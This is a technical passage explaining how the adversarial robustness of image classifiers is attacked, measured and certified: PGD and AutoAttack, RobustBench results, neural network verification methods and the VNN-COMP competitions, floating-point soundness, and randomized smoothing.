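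As with the altered digits, the right answer can change inside the set. If the question asks which drug treats a condition, a new drug name may be a second correct option. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues avoided most of this risk in the priority-based test they report in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* by swapping only brand and generic names for the same drug, using annotations by physicians.

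### Why a failed search proves nothing

Suppose the linear model rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before computing its score. Almost any tiny change to the input now leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point and finds no failure. The failure at (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) still exists, because that point is within the bound and rounding doesn't change it, so its score is still −0.15. A tester who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient but keep it in the model being attacked. PGD then finds the failure in three steps. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

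Croce and colleagues point out that a search with a poor step size or too few steps can also make a model appear more robust than it is. More searching helps, but in general it can't determine exactly how robust a model is. Computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp bound is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and no known method for doing so stays feasible as networks grow.

Restricting what the attacker knows weakens the search further. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) studied attackers who cannot query the target model. Such an attacker builds a substitute model, searches it for failures, and hopes they carry over to the target. In tests on eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node slides, the attacks often carried over much better when both models were pretrained on ImageNet, and considerably worse when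 the two were trained on different data. The paper therefore recommends, among other precautions, keeping a system's design secret. Secrecy may well stop an outsider, but it removes none of the failures inside the bound, and accuracy under such an attack is weak evidence of robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack

A common remedy for weak searches is to run several that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four, and each one runs only on the images that survived those before it:

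- PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- The same search with a loss based on the gap between the right label's score and its strongest rival's, rescaled so that multiplying all the scores by a constant makes no difference. Cross-entropy lacks this property, and a network with very large scores can flatten its gradient to almost nothing.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
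- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square patches and keeps those that help.

Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard test because it needs no tuning, combines searches with and without gradients, and gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost all the models. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, they tested a network that classified 46 correctly. Plain PGD left 29 still correct, and AutoAttack's first two parts, the adjusted searches, left 26. A tester who stopped at PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of 58%, when it was at most 52%.

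AutoAttack is still in use. Mouton and colleagues ran it at a bound of 4/255 on networks for five kinds of medical image. Networks with ordinary training scored at most 0.04% under the attack, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

### Defences that hid their gradients

The rounding model above is invented, but researchers have published many defences with a similar flaw. Athalye and colleagues described such "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. By 2020, designers of new defences were trying adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for a particular defence, and reporting that their models withstood them. Croce and colleagues recount that a group led by Tramèr then broke many of those models with better adaptive attacks.

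The leaderboard still has traces of this history. On the CIFAR-10 page for the 8/255 bound, as it stood on 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models and one ordinary one. For 16 of them, some other attack had found failures that AutoAttack missed. The difference was under 0.4 points for 12 of the 16 and much larger for these four:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best attack known | How the better attack worked |
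|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | PGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | failures carried over from the network underneath |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse would rank first by its AutoAttack score, but it ranks second because someone designed an attack for its specific mechanism. The Neural ODE defence fared worse. It was added to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56% and seemed to gain almost five points under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack the combined model is more than two points below the original network. Four other defences, two of them from major conferences, score between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack alone. The remaining models may have similar weaknesses, since some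 defences attract less attention than others.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model because standard searches are unreliable on them: those whose gradients are zero, as in the rounding example; those that behave randomly, which makes the gradient noisy; and those that solve an optimization problem for each input, which makes the gradient very slow or impossible to compute. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs, unless they come with a proof, often only hamper the search. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result on an accepted model looks unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks and invite outsiders to do the same. A high score from PGD alone is poor evidence for a new defence. Good practice now is to run AutoAttack, attack any unusual component directly, and report the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

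### Where RobustBench stands

The best listed models are:

| Dataset and bound | Robust accuracy (upper bound) | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The first and third rows are from early April 2026. The other two come from the project's documentation. The project's files were last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

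On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy has risen from 44.04% for a model published in 2018 to 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 model was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. No entry on that page is newer than 2024, so the April 2026 standings may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress. The ImageNet table omits a stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images, about 11 points above the best listed model.

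These figures describe an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and makes one kind of change, and they carry over unevenly to other kinds. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, and three ℓ∞-robust ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. But adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where one ℓ∞-robust model scores 82.82% and an ordinary one scores 73.46%. Mouton and colleagues found a similar benefit on four of their five medical datasets. On retinal scans, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 27.72% to 60.90% but lowered it on clean ones from 82.90% to 72.60%. A high leaderboard rank is therefore some reason to hope for robustness to ordinary damage, but a model still needs to be tested on the kinds of damage that matter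 for its intended use.

The figures also lack a lower bound, with one exception. RobustBench lists a small network whose designers proved that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at least 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so 40 of the 10,000 test photographs are undecided, neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unchanged photographs correctly. The leading model's robust accuracy is listed as 73.71%, but it has no proven lower bound.

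## Proving that no failure exists inside the bound

To prove that a model never fails inside the bound, one needs a claim about every point of the perturbation set. Verifiers get one by studying the margin, which is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any rival. With F_j for the score of class j, the verification problem is to find

m* = the minimum, over all x′ in S(x), of F_y(x′) − max F_j(x′), where j runs over the rivals of y.

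The model is robust at x when m* is above zero. Every input an attack tries gives an upper bound on m*, since the minimum can't exceed the margin at that input. A certificate needs a lower bound that is above zero, but it doesn't have to be close to m*. Verifiers can also bound F_y − F_j separately for each rival class j, which takes 99 bounds for a CIFAR-100 image.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the model robust or returns an input on which the model fails. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier could also measure the robust radius by repeatedly halving the range of ε that must contain the first failure.

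### Why exact answers are expensive

Most networks that people verify are built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to minimize. But k units have up to 2^k combinations of signs, or about 10^15 for 50 units.

There is probably no general way around this. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for solving satisfiability grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

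The translation from logic into a network is short enough to write down. One of the test sets that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe consists of such translations. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v ReLU units and two outputs. Here is one construction of that size:

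- The clause "p or q or not r" becomes the unit ReLU(r − p − q). With inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- Each variable p adds ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) to the second output. This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output of zero rules out fractional inputs.

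An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is a solution of the formula. A verifier that always decided quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### Interval bounds

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one margin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

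At the input (1, 0), both units equal 1 and the margin is 1.5. Let the ℓ∞ bound be 0.6, so x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from −0.6 to 0.6.

Interval propagation carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −0.2 and 2.2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.2, so the margin is at least 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not rule out a failure.

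Interval propagation combines two worst cases that can't happen together. The first unit is zero only if x₂ is at least 0.4 and the second only if x₂ is at most −0.4, but the method ignores that both units depend on the same x₂. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer. But the method is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. It certifies this network at every bound below 0.375, while the nearest real failure, at (0.25, 0), is 0.75 away.

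### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For any slope α between 0 and 1,

ReLU(z) ≥ αz,

because αz is no more than z when z is positive and no more than zero when z is negative. Replacing each unit with such a line gives a linear lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ α₁(x₁ − x₂) + α₂(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5.

The dual norm gives the minimum of a linear function over the perturbation set, as it did for the linear model attacked earlier. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others.

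| α₁ | α₂ | Linear lower bound | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | x₁ − 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2x₁ − 0.5 | 0.3 |

With both slopes at 1, x₂ cancels and the bound is 0.3, which proves the network robust. This bound is exact, because the margin at (0.4, 0) is 0.3. Poorly chosen slopes can give a looser bound than intervals do, as the second row shows.

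In a deep network, the verifier makes this replacement layer by layer, from the output back to the input. CROWN, the method that most current verifiers build on, sets the slopes by a fixed rule. α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent. The bound holds at every step, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound rises above zero.

Only some units need a relaxation. If a unit's input can't be negative anywhere in the perturbation set, the unit passes it on unchanged. If the input can't be positive, the unit always outputs zero. The remaining units, whose inputs may have either sign, are called unstable. They become more common as ε grows, which is one reason large bounds are harder to certify.

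Tools from another tradition use zonotopes to track how quantities depend on each other. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, so x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ contain the same error term for x₂, which can still cancel if the two are added later.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is exact on the example because both units enter the margin with a positive sign. Suppose the last layer computed 3.25 − h₁ − h₂ instead. The verifier now needs upper bounds on the units, and the best single line above a ReLU with inputs from −0.2 to 2.2 joins its two end points:

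ReLU(z) ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.2).

This line allows h₁ + h₂ to reach 3.3, so the margin could be as low as −0.05. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 3.2, so the true minimum margin is 0.05. The network is robust, but no choice of slopes can prove it, since slopes affect only the lower lines.

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases in which the relaxation has less to approximate. For the original margin, h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, splitting on the sign of each unit's input gives four cases:

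1. Both inputs are positive or zero. The margin is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
2. Only x₁ + x₂ is negative. The margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is below −x₁, this is more than 2x₁ − 0.5, and so more than 0.3.
3. Only x₁ − x₂ is negative. By symmetry, the margin is again more than 0.3.
4. Both are negative. Then their sum, 2x₁, is negative too, which is impossible because x₁ is at least 0.4.

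The smallest value over the four cases is 0.3, as before. For the altered margin, the same split gives a minimum of 0.05, which proves that no failure exists inside the bound, something relaxation couldn't prove.

The second case works only if the verifier uses the fact that defines it. Over the whole perturbation set, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 falls to −0.7. β-CROWN brings the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 into the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero up. Adding β(x₁ + x₂) can only lower the expression wherever the condition holds, so the result is still a valid lower bound for that case:

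(1 + β)x₁ + (β − 1)x₂ − 0.5.

At β = 1, the second input cancels and the minimum over the whole set is 0.3. The verifier gets the benefit of the split while still minimizing a linear function over a simple set, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of cases at once.

Splitting every unstable unit makes the method complete, but may produce the 2^k cases that made the problem hard. In practice, the verifier bounds each case first and splits it further only if the bound is below zero. It can split the input instead of the units. Dividing the range of x₂ into six strips of width 0.2 proves the original example with interval bounds alone, at a margin of 0.1. Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs, but halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph would produce 2^3072 boxes.

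### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Relaxation and branching start again for every input. A Lipschitz certificate does most of its work in advance. The scores F have Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

The radius follows in two steps. A change δ moves the vector of scores by a length of at most L‖δ‖₂. The difference between two entries of a vector can change by at most √2 times the length of the move, which happens when one entry falls and the other rises by the same amount. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the prediction can't change while

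‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

If the margin is 1.5 and L is 1, the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. Running the network once gives the margin and therefore the certificate. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself rather than for the separate scores, the factor √2 disappears. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this link between margin and radius to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

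The hard part is finding L. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For ReLU, the constant is 1. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. In the small network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the last stretches by at most √2, so the product is 2. The certified radius is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, which equals the distance to the nearest failure.

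The example is favorable because its first layer stretches all directions equally. Suppose instead that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million. Zhang and colleagues call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous for this reason.

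They try to keep the pretrained network anyway, by estimating L near each input and rejecting inputs whose margin is suspiciously small. In tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack within the bound, though the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of the attacks. However, at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%.

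### Networks with a constant of 1

The alternative is to build the network so that the product bound is tight. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A layer that multiplies by such a matrix has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any number of these layers in a row, which matches the product of their individual constants.

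The matrix is hard to keep orthogonal during training because an ordinary gradient step breaks orthogonality. Earlier designs trained a matrix A that did not have to be orthogonal and computed an orthogonal one from it at every step, for example with the Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which is orthogonal when Aᵀ = −A. Such formulas require matrix inverses or similar operations, which take a lot of computation in large networks.

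*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly. Each training step multiplies it by a small rotation, the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough, and an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors still accumulate, so the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

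A network for images must also combine neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, a weighted sum over a small window. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its window has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, up to a change of sign. They therefore shift some of the channels by one position in each direction and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of some channels, which also has a constant of 1.

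The results below are for ℓ2 bounds.

| Dataset | Parameters | Correct, unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with synthetic training images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
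| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

A second ImageNet network of the same size, trained for a larger bound, certified 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 bound of 1 and classified 41.0% of unchanged images correctly.

These are large networks by the standards of certification, and the gains came partly from size. At the bound of 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2% with 51 million parameters, while LipNeXt used 2 billion. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points, but the strongest earlier network in their table reached 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt, with 86 million parameters and synthetic training data. Larger networks did not always do better. Without synthetic images, a LipNeXt network a quarter of the size certified more CIFAR-10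 images at 72/255 and 108/255 than the one with 256 million parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

The bounds are also small. A change of ℓ2 size 36/255, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, moves each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 84.97% at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a smaller bound of 108/255 (about 0.42). Part of this gap may come from failures that the attacks missed, but it is so large that it probably also reflects accuracy lost in making the network easy to certify.

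Certificates based on random noise are the main alternative for ℓ2 bounds. They need thousands of runs of the network per image and hold only at a stated confidence level, but they put fewer restrictions on the network's design.

### Training for certificates

A verifier usually proves little about a network trained without verification in mind, as Melis and colleagues found with their adversarially trained teachers.

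Adversarial training lowers only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because its search can miss worse changes. Certified training lowers an upper bound. At each step it runs a fast incomplete verifier to find the lowest margin that the verifier can't rule out, then adjusts the weights to raise that margin. Once the margin is above zero, the training image has a certificate.

Researchers have often certified more inputs after training with plain interval bounds than with linear relaxations, even though the relaxations are tighter. The small network illustrates a possible reason. Its true minimum margin is 0.3, but its interval bound is −0.5. If both units instead have weights (1, 0), so that h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₁), the margin is unchanged wherever |x₂| ≤ |x₁|, but the interval bound rises to 0.3 because there is no longer any cancellation, which interval bounds ignore. Training on interval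 bounds pushes the weights towards such networks, where these bounds are nearly exact. The linear relaxation already gives 0.3 for the first network, so training on it does not push the weights in this direction, and its remaining errors can build up in a deep network.

Another reason is that a tighter bound can be harder to optimize. CROWN's usual rule gives an unstable unit a lower line of slope 1 if its input range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. For a range from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the unit's lower bound is 0. If a small change in the weights raises the upper end to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps.

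A loose bound is therefore useful during training, because it shapes the network, but not afterwards, when a tighter verifier certifies at least as many inputs. Training with the loose bound also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, since a network that avoids cancellation can represent fewer functions well. A compromise is to train mostly on attacked images and add a small interval term to the loss. One vision transformer in the 2025 competition was trained with such a term, weighted at 0.01.

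### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding an input that violates it, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and each benchmark's scores are scaled proportionally so that the best tool gets 100.

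In 2025 there were 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones with less support. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The table shows the results on the regular benchmarks, with the number of wrong answers under two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, a failing input counts only if it violates the property when the organizers run it, with no numerical error allowed. The tolerant rule allows an error of one millionth.

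| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong, strict rule | Wrong, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN combines the linear relaxation and branch and bound described above, with further refinements. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on this approach. SobolBox, in last place, only samples inputs and declares a property proven if the samples give no sign of a violation. Its 437 wrong answers illustrate the difference between a failed search and a proof.

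The winner solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%, and 81% of the extended ones. In 1,082 of the 2,575, it found a failure rather than proving that none existed. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the regular instances, and its networks for classifying sentences have only about 4,000 parameters. The winner did less well on photographs, solving 64.5% of instances on CIFAR-100 and 87.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, though the benchmarks' designers had first removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

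The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 25 benchmarks. That may have favoured its tool, but the tool also led on most of the others. An earlier analysis, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, found that the leading verifiers complemented one another and that none consistently dominated, including in the 2022 competition. This was less true by 2025, when α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on all 16 regular benchmarks under the tolerant rule.

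Progress is easier to see on older problems such as ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verification runs on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances, each within a 116-second limit.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 of its instances, though some allowed only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of their instances. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, and so is the function the network computes.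 The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more unstable units, and α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of its instances, while the runner-up solved 35%.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports a ranking of 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended benchmarks with 245. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching, came ninth. Its purpose is to show which benchmarks have become too easy to tell good verifiers apart.

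### Rounding errors

All the proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore prove a margin of 1 for a network whose computed margin is 0. In 2021, Jia and Rinard searched for and found inputs on which a complete verifier had declared a network robust, but the network as actually computed failed inside the bound.

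The competition ran into the same problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware but satisfied it on another, so they scored the results twice, under a strict rule and a tolerant one. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 failures, so the two must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. Both answers earned points under the strict rule, but the tolerant rule counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, which reduced its score on that benchmark from 100 to 0. Rounding may not fully explain the contradictions, because NNV includes a statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

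The SoundnessBench benchmark tests directly for false proofs. Each of its 50 instances contains a failure that its designers hid from ordinary searches, so any claimed proof is wrong. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT claimed 12, and both tools received points for them under the strict rule.

For 2026, the organizers began requiring failing inputs to lie exactly inside the perturbation set and computing the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If that output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers can't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases, because the fixed version also rounds.

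A verifier can protect its proofs from its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. To cover the network as it runs, the verifier must also allow for the network's own rounding errors. In 2025, when PyRAT ran on ordinary processors, its developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction. In 2026 they ran it on a graphics processor and limited the claim to ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN's developers offer a choice of 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but 64-bit arithmetic only makes rounding errors smaller and doesn't bound them. LipNeXt's certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but Hu and colleagues trained it in a 16-bit format and give no bound on how far rounding moves the constant from 1.

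A failing input is easy to check by running the network on it. The competition has no comparable check for a claimed proof, so it relies on another tool finding a failure to show that the proof is wrong. This is a particular concern for a verifier written largely by an AI system, such as Vibecheck, because its code may contain errors that nobody has looked for. Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

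## Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier from a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, and certifies the robustness of that classifier rather than the network itself. It uses only the network's predictions, so the network can have any size or architecture.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with first proposing randomized smoothing as a provable defence, though with a looser guarantee.

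### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the original model, called the base classifier, and choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy of an input, add to each of its values an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

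If the MRI model f outputs "tumour" on 93% of the noisy copies of a scan, g outputs "tumour", even if f outputs "no tumour" on the scan itself.

The certificate applies only to g. The base classifier f may still fail on inputs very close to x, so a hospital that certified g but ran f once instead of a hundred times to save compute would have no guarantee.

### Why the vote can't shift quickly

A small change δ to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so f gives many of the same answers. The proof bounds how many votes the leading class could lose.

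Take two classes, and let p_A be the probability that f answers A on a noisy copy of x. Since the proof assumes nothing else about f, it must allow for every region of inputs on which f might answer A, provided that the region contains a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst region is the one that contains the least of the shifted cloud. At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is

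exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it is smallest for points far in the opposite direction. The worst region therefore starts there and extends forwards until it contains a share p_A of the original cloud. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to δ. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

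Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. Moving the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards it leaves class A with a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this lower bound exceeds 1/2, which holds when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

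With more than two classes, the proof also needs a limit on the runner-up, B. Its share grows fastest if its region is a half-space at the far end, and it can then rise from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds this, which gives the radius

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the two vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares but a majority vote that the change alters. For a linear classifier with two classes, R is the exact distance to the boundary. The linear model attacked earlier could withstand ℓ2 changes up to 0.39, so smoothing would give that radius at every σ. A neural network's boundary is not flat, so g may well be robust beyond R, but showing this would take more information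 about f.

### From votes to a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent label as A.
2. Run f on many fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A. At an error rate of 0.001, this is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would have a probability of exactly 0.001.
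4. Treat all the remaining probability as the runner-up's, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because A may have led the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those copies would count the luck as evidence.

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A is safe because no rival can have more than the remaining votes, but it gives a smaller radius than necessary when many rivals share those votes. If A has 40% and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives no certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends the full formula especially for high noise, which spreads the votes over more classes.

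At σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.90 on p_A gives a radius of 0.64, and a lower bound of 0.99 gives 1.16. Reaching 0.99 takes about 99,100 votes out of 100,000. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1, because a slightly smaller value could easily produce the same result. With n copies and an error rate of 0.001, the highest possible lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
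|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from a thousand noisy copies to a million takes a thousand times as much computation but less than doubles the largest radius that can be certified. This limit does not depend on the quality of the model, and it makes plots of certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers drop suddenly to zero.

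Each noisy copy of an image requires one run of the network. With 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card, so they certified only 500 ImageNet images. At that speed, the usual 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days.

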